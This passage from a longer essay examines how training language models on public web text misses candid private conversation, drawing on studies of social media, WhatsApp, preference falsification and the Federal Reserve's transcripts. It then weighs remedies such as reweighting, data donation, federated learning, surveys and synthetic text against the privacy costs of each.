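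The team also used language models trained on Facebook posts to estimate each person's depression, stress and life satisfaction, and compared the estimates with questionnaire answers. For depression, the correlation was 0.36 using Facebook posts and 0.29 using text messages. The gaps for all three measures were not statistically significant, so public posts may reveal roughly as much about a person's mental health as private messages do. But both depression correlations are weak, and a study of 120 people can easily miss a real difference. With a second type of model, the depression correlations were 0.25 for Facebook posts and 0.08 for text messages, and even that larger gap was not significant.

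*Finsta gets all my bad pictures* (Huang and Vitak, 2022) found a sharper contrast among 98 US students who each had a main Instagram account and a smaller second one, mostly for close friends. The students labelled the topics of 499 of their own posts.

| Topic | Main account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays and travel | 24.2% | 8.6% |
| Politics | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Health | 2.5% | 5.5% |
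| Struggles and challenges | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Complaints and venting | 0% | 17.3% |

The students averaged about 30 posts in six months on the second account and 6.5 on the main one. If the percentages held for all their posts, more than nine in ten of their posts about struggles were on the second account, though a few very active students inflate that average. Only 1.6% of invited students took part, and most of those who did were women. Nearly half had also set their main account to private, so a crawler could not have read either account.

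Earlier studies that Huang and Vitak cite have conflicting findings on which account shows the real person. In one, students described themselves as more authentic on the second account, and also more disagreeable. In another, students showed more of their actual selves on the main account.

Home life in particular seems to stay private. In *Impact of Contextual Factors on Snapchat Public Sharing*, Habib, Shah and Vaish (2019) asked 1,515 US Snapchat users about the last photo or video they had shared only with friends and the last they had shared publicly. Users had taken half of the friends-only posts at home, compared with 28% of the public ones. They were also about twice as likely to have been with family when they took the friends-only posts.

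The same person may move between public and private. Keküllüoğlu, Vaniea and Magdy (2022), in *Understanding Privacy Switching Behaviour on Twitter*, monitored 107,000 accounts that started out "protected", meaning that only approved followers could read them. Within three months, about 40% had become public at least once. Users said they locked their accounts to share personal things and unlocked them to reach people who didn't follow them. Unlocking also let anyone read everything they had written while locked, including text meant only for followers.

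People can also be candid in public if nobody knows who they are. *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (2020) found that Reddit accounts with "throwaway" or "anonymous" in their names used more intimate language than other accounts in the same communities. The patient's pseudonymous post about her back pain could therefore be as frank as her message to her family. For training data, the writer's anonymity may matter as much as the size of the audience.

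### Mental health posts after Twitter changed hands

People may also keep posting about a sensitive subject but reveal less. In *X-pressing Intimacy*, Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happened after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. They collected about 824,000 tweets from January 2018 to February 2023 in which people appeared to disclose a mental health condition or suicidal thoughts, then used a language model to sort them by intimacy. A low-intimacy tweet might only name a condition, a moderate one described feelings or everyday difficulties, and a high-intimacy one gave a detailed private account.

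After the sale, the low-intimacy share of tweets about borderline personality disorder rose by 13.6 percentage points, and the moderate-intimacy share fell by almost as much. The low-intimacy share also rose by about 5 points for tweets about depression and about 3 points for those about anxiety, while tweets about suicidal thoughts became slightly more intimate. Only the shift for borderline personality disorder differed significantly from the trend in a sample of general tweets.

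The general tweets are a poor comparison, because nearly all of them were already low-intimacy and had little room to change. The data also cover only three months after the sale. Pal and colleagues did not follow individual users, so they can't tell whether people became more guarded or more open users left. In either case, Twitter had proportionally fewer posts in which people with the disorder described coping, relationships and treatment. A model could have learned from such posts how to talk to someone who has the disorder.

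### What WhatsApp collections show

Researchers have collected many WhatsApp messages, but mostly from groups that anyone can join. For *WhatsApp, Doc?*, Garimella and Tyson (2018) searched the web for invitation links and joined a random selection of the groups they found. In six months they gathered 454,000 messages from 178 groups with about 45,000 members.

These groups are very different from a family chat. They had 143 members on average, and 85% of them included people from more than ten countries. Links appeared in 39% of messages. The most active 1% of members sent 37% of the messages, and three-quarters of members sent fewer than five each. Researchers can use such a collection to study which languages people use on WhatsApp and which websites they share, but not how siblings talk privately about a parent.

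### Preference falsification

Public text can mislead a model even when nobody keeps quiet, because people sometimes claim to want things they don't. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification and defines it, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, The New Republic's review of his 1995 book, quotes a Hungarian who said a year after the revolution that "you can't find a Communist anywhere". Some people had presumably faked support for the old government, and others may have faked opposition to it afterwards. A model trained on public statements from either period would learn a false picture of what Hungarians wanted.

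A false statement distorts a sample more than silence does. Suppose 100 people are caring for an ageing parent, and 40 of them privately find it too much. If 20 of the 40 say nothing and everyone else writes one honest post, 20 of the 80 posts, or 25%, come from people who say it is too much. If the silent 20 instead write that they are glad to do it, the share falls to 20%. They may also invent reasons for being glad, and a model would learn those too.

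*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) measured this kind of distortion in an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Students rated how much they agreed with statements on topics such as reparations for slavery and preferred pronouns. Braghieri promised some of them anonymity and hinted to others that fellow students might see their answers and names.

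Students who thought others might see their answers gave more socially acceptable ones, by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

Braghieri also showed that a distortion doesn't always destroy information. Suppose people rate their willingness to take in an ageing parent from 0 to 10, and everyone adds 2 points when relatives can see the answer. A reader who knows this can subtract 2 to recover the true rating. But if half add nothing and half add 4, the reader can't tell whether a public answer of 8 reflects a true rating of 8 or 4.

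The students distorted their opinions unevenly. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an account of the version published in 2024, reports that public statements were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones. Other students tended to take the public statements at face value unless the researchers pointed out the social pressure. A language model might make the same mistake, although its training data also includes a great deal about how people hide their opinions. No experiment has tested which effect is stronger.

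### What a model could miss without candid text

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to move his mother into a care home, after promising her he never would. If carers write publicly about devotion and admit only in private that they are exhausted, a model trained on the public posts will misjudge what people in his position want. It might encourage him to keep his promise when most carers would privately tell him to get help. Braghieri's results make this plausible, but they concern politics on a liberal campus, and nobody has measured how much carers falsify their feelings.

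A model trained on public text is also likely to expect too much conflict over politics, because the most hostile partisans post the most. It could, for example, overestimate how much strangers hate each other over immigration. But it could expect too little conflict within families, since the students in Huang and Vitak's study put none of their complaints on their main accounts. It could then underestimate how often siblings resent each other over who looks after their mother.

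The man's family may also settle the question in a conversation that few people would post. His sister apologises for leaving everything to him, he admits he doesn't know what is right, and they agree to try the home for a month. A model that had read many such exchanges might be better at helping him reach a compromise. This is conjecture, because none of these comparisons counted apologies, expressions of doubt or moral advice. Novels, advice columns and public forums contain all three, so a model trained without private messages would still have plenty of examples.

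### Reasons not to learn values from private talk

People who expect an audience often speak more carefully. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. Its members believed the tapes of their meetings were erased, until they learned in October 1993 that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared what members said before and after the change.

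The meetings became more scripted and less interactive. To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, Hansen's team compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. The newer members used more numbers and covered more topics in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for. In the more spontaneous discussion of policy, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

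Publicity therefore made newer members better prepared but also more conformist. Colleagues took up the newer members' topics more often after the change, which suggests that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity harmed. But these were senior officials with professional reputations, and people posting under pseudonyms have much less to lose.

Public advice is also easier to correct. If someone on a forum tells the man to hide sedatives in his mother's food, a nurse who reads the thread can object. A group chat of three siblings may not include anyone who knows the danger.

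Private talk can also be crueller. The siblings might mock their mother's confusion in messages they would be ashamed to publish. Braghieri found that private answers were less socially acceptable, which fits this concern, though an unpopular opinion is not necessarily prejudiced. Private talk can also be warmer. *Are you really smiling?*, a study of emojis, found that people used them to express more emotion in private than in public, and that the gap was larger for positive feelings.

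Training a model on cruel messages will not necessarily make it cruel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, misaligned examples spread throughout pretraining did no lasting harm, though they were about AI systems, not relatives.

Even an honest record of private talk would only show what people say and how often. If 70 of 100 families hid a parent's dementia diagnosis from the parent, a model could learn from this that hiding it is common, but not whether it is right. Counting opinions in public text has the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer public text as a source of values.

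### Knowing what people value and adopting it

These arguments conflict less once we distinguish knowing human values from adopting them. A model knows what people value if it can predict what they want and how they will react, and it adopts a value if it acts on that value. For example, a good carer for someone with dementia knows that her patient wants to drive but doesn't hand over the keys.

Developers can choose many of the values an assistant adopts. They can write that it should respect the mother's wishes and protect her son's health, and train it on examples, without counting how many people agree. But the assistant still has to work out what the mother wants and how her son is coping, which requires knowing about people like them.

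Suppose the developers want the assistant to ask about a carer's own health whenever there is at least a 30% chance that he is struggling. In the earlier example, 40% of carers were struggling but only 20% of the posts admitted it. An assistant that took its estimate from honest posts would ask the man how he is coping, but an assistant with the same values that took its estimate from the falsified posts would not.

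The loss of candid text therefore threatens a model's knowledge of people more directly than its values. That knowledge is also harder for developers to restore, because they can state a value in a sentence, but someone has to find out how many carers are close to collapse before they can state that. Post-training may not help, since it made several models worse at predicting people's responses in psychology experiments.

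The separation is incomplete. Missing candid text could also change which values the assistant acts on when post-training includes no relevant example, perhaps on breaking a promise to a parent.

### Who loses most

The harm probably falls unevenly, although no study has measured which groups' candid writing has disappeared from training data. The same proportional loss can leave a small language with almost nothing on a subject. Suppose one public thread in 1,000 is about caring for a parent with dementia, and nine-tenths of all threads disappear. A language with a million threads would go from 1,000 on the subject to about 100, while a language with 5,000 threads would probably go from five to one or none.

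A model could fill in the medical facts from English text. It would be less likely to guess local customs correctly, such as which child is expected to take in a parent, or whether using a care home would disgrace the family. This is conjecture too, but the man's decision could depend on such customs.

Where messaging apps are the main way people use the internet, much everyday conversation may never have been on the open web, and so would be missing from old web archives too. Garimella and Tyson cite figures showing WhatsApp on more than 94% of Android devices in India. More than half of the people in the groups they studied had Indian phone numbers, and the messages included thousands in Gujarati, Tamil and Marathi.

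Stigmatised groups have the most reason to avoid a public audience. Huang and Vitak cite research in which people with chronic illnesses chose where to talk about their health based on who would see it, and often moved to platforms that suited them better. The patient with back pain might also move after one hostile reply.

Other people would still write about these groups in public. If people with borderline personality disorder stopped describing their daily lives publicly, a crawler could still collect articles by clinicians and complaints from former partners. A model trained on that text might describe the symptoms well but predict poorly how someone with the disorder would want a friend to respond.

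## Ways to recover what the open web leaves out

To make up for missing conversation, developers can give more weight to some of the remaining text, ask people to donate private chats, train on messages that stay on people's phones, survey people, or write the missing text themselves. Which method works depends on whether the text was blocked, kept private or never written.

### Giving scarce text more weight

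Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could measure which kinds of site refuse crawlers and adjust their sampling to compensate. They mention the idea in one sentence and did not test it. Survey researchers have long used a similar method. Applied to web text, it would give each text that is still available a weight of 1 divided by the share of its group that is still available.

Suppose readers leave 1,000 comments on news sites with high factual reporting and 1,000 on sites with low factual reporting, spread evenly across the sites in each group. If 55.4% of the first group and 3.7% of the second block the crawler, the rates found for GPTBot, it can collect 446 comments from the first group and 963 from the second. The first group's share of the comments falls from 50% to about 32%. Weighting each comment from the first group by 1/0.446, or 2.24, and each comment from the second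 by 1/0.963, or 1.04, restores the even split.

The developer would show the model each scarce comment about twice as often. This adds little privacy risk because the text is already public, although models are more likely to memorise passages they see repeatedly.

The weights restore the balance between the two groups, but only by using readers of sites that stay open as stand-ins for readers of sites that block crawlers. Suppose ten of the first 1,000 comments came from people caring for a parent with dementia, and all ten were on sites that now block crawlers. None of the 446 remaining comments mentions the subject, so multiplying by 2.24 cannot restore it.

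Silence is harder to correct for than blocking because no robots.txt file records it. The developer needs an outside estimate of how many people hold each view. On the example forum, where the minority made up 40% of members but only 25% of posters, counting each minority post twice would restore its share to 40%. But the minority's strong believers, who post more readily than its milder members, would still supply most of its text.

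### Donated conversation

People can donate data from conversations that web crawlers can't reach. Schaffner, Brohn and colleagues (2024), in *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data*, collected information about 36 private chats from ten people in the United States. More than 80% of the chats had only two members. Typically, about 1% of the messages contained a link, compared with 39% in the public groups that Garimella and Tyson joined.

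Exporting a WhatsApp chat takes a minute. The user picks the export option from the chat's menu, chooses whether to include media, and sends the resulting text file to another app. *ChatDashboard* (Kohne and Montag, 2023), which describes software for collecting these files, reports that an export holds up to 40,000 messages, or 10,000 with media. The file doesn't show which message a reply was quoting. It also omits emoji reactions, so a thumbs-down sent as a reaction to a complaint would be missing.

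Anonymising the file is much harder. ChatDashboard can replace senders' names with placeholders and shorten web links to the name of the site, but people can mention anything in a message, so its anonymising mode also deletes the text. For *Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data*, Hakobyan, Hillmann and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,500 chats from 85 people and kept little more than the time and length of each message. Researchers can use such records to study how evenly two friends share a conversation, but a language model has nothing to learn from them. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that removing the content can remove what a study is about.

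A donation meant for training would therefore have to include the words, many of which other people wrote. *Synopsis* (2025) points out that the simplest form of donation gives researchers everything the donor has received as well as sent. Schaffner's team also surveyed 334 US WhatsApp users, and 96.1% said that a member who joins a study should get the other members' consent before researchers collect anything. Only 41% trusted their contacts to share data appropriately.

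Requiring everyone's consent changes which chats researchers can get. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing. Someone donating a chat with one friend would get consent 80% of the time, but someone donating a six-person family chat would get it from all five relatives only 33% of the time (0.8^5). Relatives influence one another, so the real figure would differ, but a family in the middle of a quarrel seems especially unlikely to agree. ChatDashboard can instead drop the messages of anyone who has not consented. The file would then show, for example, a man apologising to his sister but not what she had said.

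Donors can also hold things back. Schaffner's app collected only links and simple counts, and it let people delete links before sending them. Three of the ten participants deleted links, in eight of the 36 chats. This control protects donors, but it means the sample again leaves out what people choose not to share.

Volunteers differ from other people, too. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked 913 German Facebook users for two files, one listing when they had logged in and the other listing topics Facebook thought would interest them. Although 725 users said they were willing, the researchers could match files to only 345, or 38% of the people they asked. People who trusted researchers more were more likely both to agree and to donate successfully. Women were 7 percentage points less likely than men to say they were willing.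 Donors and non-donors did not differ in how often they used Facebook, so volunteering does not bias every measurement.

Even 38% is probably too optimistic for family chats, because the files contained no messages and everyone in the study had already let researchers install tracking software on a device. *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual donation rate at no more than 25% when researchers ask at the end of a survey. Keusch et al. (2025) found that older adults who donated activity data from their phones reported better health than the full survey sample. Collections that rely on donation may therefore miss people such as a patient with chronic back pain.

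*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a larger collection, with more than 5 million messages from 5,953 groups, donated by 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. But the team analysed only information about the messages, such as when people sent them, to protect the participants. They also accepted only groups with more than five participants, which excludes many family chats, and did not try to make the donors representative by gender. In a smaller study, *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024), all 31 donors from one village were men, so no women-only group could enter the sample.

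At a generous estimate of 20 tokens per message, 5 million messages contain 100 million tokens, about one part in 59,000 of the final Olmo 3 mix. Donated chats are therefore probably more useful for checking a corpus than for adding to it. If researchers found that exhausted carers appear twice as often in donated chats as in a web corpus, developers could use that ratio as a starting point for weighting the corpus, as long as they also accounted for who had volunteered.

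### Training on messages that stay on the phone

Federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's text in one place. A server sends copies of the model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on the messages stored there and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The server then averages these changes to update the model. The developer never receives the messages, but the changes can still reveal some of what they contained.

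Differential privacy limits that leak. During training, the program caps how much any one example or person can change the model and adds random noise to the total. The guarantee takes this form:

*P*(result with her messages) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(result without them) + *δ*

Here a "result" is any outcome of training, such as a model that repeats her diagnosis. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for exceptions. If *ε* is 2, her messages can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely as it would be without them, apart from that allowance.

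Google uses both methods for the small models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It was the largest open model of its kind at the time, and Google judged it about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google trained it on its own computers using a conventional corpus, and the privacy guarantee, with *ε* of at most 2, covers single passages of 1,024 tokens. VaultGemma doesn't show that a capable assistant could learn from private chats. Through 2026, no developer appears to have reported pretraining a leading chatbot on private messages this way.

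Group chats create a further problem because every member's phone holds a copy of the conversation. If the guarantee covers each phone with *ε* = 2 and the patient's complaint is on four phones, the limits multiply, so her complaint could make an outcome up to *e*^8, or nearly 3,000, times as likely. A stronger guarantee for each phone would fix this but require more noise.

Noise also obscures rare speech the most. A model can learn about exhaustion from thousands of families without depending on any one of them, but with strong privacy protection it should learn almost nothing about an unusual reaction to a back operation that only one family describes. These methods could therefore recover common experiences that people discuss only in private, but not the rarest ones. Developers also couldn't read the messages to remove dangerous advice, such as hiding sedatives in someone's food.

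### Asking people directly

A survey can measure how common a view is, but it can't recover the conversations in which people express it. In the earlier example, 40% of carers privately found looking after a parent too much, but this view appeared in only 20% of the posts. If a random sample of 1,000 carers answered anonymously and honestly, the survey would put the figure at 40%, give or take 3 points. Developers could use that estimate to weight posts or to check how a model describes carers.

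Other projects ask people to judge what models write. PRISM, published in 2024, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and values, and had them rate answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons between model answers, made by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Developers can use such ratings in post-training to make assistants suit more people. But the ratings only show which model answers people prefer, and don't capture how they talk with family or friends. PRISM's conversations are also all in English, despite the range of countries its participants came from.

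*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models summarised groups of these opinions, and another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and judged how well a summary represented it. In a subsequent test of 18 models, the summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Developers who collect rare opinions can therefore lose them when they ask a model to summarise the results.

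Although the dataset is meant to support public deliberation, its participants wrote alone. Nobody answered an objection, changed their mind or apologised. The researchers also chose the questions, so the data can't reveal worries they didn't think to ask about.

People's priorities also shift with the person they are talking to. For *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and had a language model rate each conversation for ten values, including achievement, security and tradition. The standard questionnaire for these values gives each person a single profile, but their method produced one for each relationship. In one example, achievement stood out in chats with an academic adviser.

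The team then tested whether these profiles could help identify which relationship a new conversation came from. Using the profiles doubled the odds of a correct guess, which would raise the success rate from 25% to 40% for someone with four chats. The differences are therefore real but modest. Some of them probably reflect subject matter, since people have more occasion to discuss achievement with an adviser than with a cousin.

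Before seeing any results, participants had also written down the differences they expected, and their answers tended to agree with the profiles. People can evidently report some of these differences when asked about particular relationships. Researchers could survey carers about what they tell their siblings and their doctor, but the survey would still miss the wording, the hesitations and the replies. *Value Faces* can't supply those for training either, because the team deleted the messages after rating them.

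### Writing the missing text

A developer can also pay people to write the missing conversations or have a model generate them. A small amount of text can have a large effect, as the added stories about well-behaved AI systems did. The new conversations can cover languages with few speakers, or situations such as breaking a promise to a parent, without exposing a real family.

Invented text can't show how common an experience is. If a developer believes that 20% of carers are struggling and commissions 100 threads to match, 20 of the threads will describe someone struggling. A model trained on them will learn the 20% figure even if the true figure is 40%, and neither the threads nor a test based on the same assumption would reveal the mistake.

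Machine-written pages tend to be more alike and more cheerful than human-written ones, so a model asked to write a hundred family arguments may produce a hundred versions of the same polite disagreement. Paid writers know more about families, but they may leave out anything they would be embarrassed for the company's staff to read.

Real people can check invented text before anyone trains on it. Carers could read the threads and mark anything unrealistic, and an anonymous survey could set the proportions. In April 2025, Apple announced an automated version for users who had agreed to share data about their devices. Apple sends numerical summaries of synthetic emails to those devices, which compare them with the users' own emails and report the closest matches with added noise. Apple learns which synthetic emails are realistic without reading the real ones. Like any matching method, this one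 can select only from what has already been invented, so it would miss a detail like the sibling who meets the doctor at the school gate unless a synthetic email had included it.

### The case for leaving private talk alone

Many people moved to closed channels so that strangers could not read their conversations, yet all of these methods are meant to make up for the loss of those conversations. The patient may have told her family about the pain in a private message because only they would know. If a company finds a technical way to learn from that message anyway, it defeats her reason for sending it privately.

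In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when people are comfortable with private information being shared. They asked 169 people about 60 invented situations in which someone passes on such information, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each situation, a language model wrote nine versions of the message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how easily a reader could identify the person discussed. Participants imagined themselves as the sender, the recipient or the person discussed, and said whether they would be comfortable with each version.

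| Detail in the message | Not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 74% comfortable | 57% | 37% |
| Moderate | 68% | 51% | 33% |
| Very detailed | 56% | 44% | 29% |

Removing identifying details from a very detailed message raised acceptance from 29% to 56%, while making a fully identifiable message vaguer raised it only to 37%. Anonymising donated chats would therefore answer more objections than trimming their detail. But in 44% of cases people were still uncomfortable with a detailed message that identified nobody, and conversations without detail are of little use for training.

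Acceptance also depended on the situation. All 169 participants set different limits in at least two situations, and Guo's team found that the same person's answers differed between any two situations on about 36% of the versions, on average. The sender, recipient and information all changed between situations, so the results can't isolate the recipient's effect, and the study didn't ask about AI training. But the results do show that permission to share something in one setting is a poor guide to permission in another. The patient may be happy for her mother to tell an aunt about her back, but not for a developer to have the message.

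Software could not reliably make the decision for her. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 62% of answers with no information about the participant, and 72% when given that person's answers in six other situations. A filter with a 28% error rate would donate many messages their writers wanted to keep private.

In Schaffner's survey, 83.5% also said their willingness to share WhatsApp data would depend on the goals of the research. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), researchers asked adults in Switzerland to donate the anonymised questions they had just asked a chatbot, to help improve its quality. Some participants could also choose what the data might be used for and how long it would be kept. Such a request is much narrower than one for a family's chat history because it covers only the donor's own words, so no relative has to consent.

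Collecting private conversations could also make them less candid. If people learned that companies were training on family chats, even with strong mathematical guarantees of privacy, some would probably become more guarded there too, as newer members of the US interest-rate committee did once they expected the public to read their transcripts. A relative who discovered that someone had donated the family chat might react like one of Schaffner's respondents, who said of such a person, "I wouldn't write to them again."

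The strongest reply is that people can also be harmed by being absent from the data. An assistant that underestimates how many carers are struggling may give bad advice to a carer who has never posted anything. But that carer could help correct the estimate without handing over family messages, by answering an anonymous survey or giving a paid interview, knowing at the time who will read the answers and what they are for.
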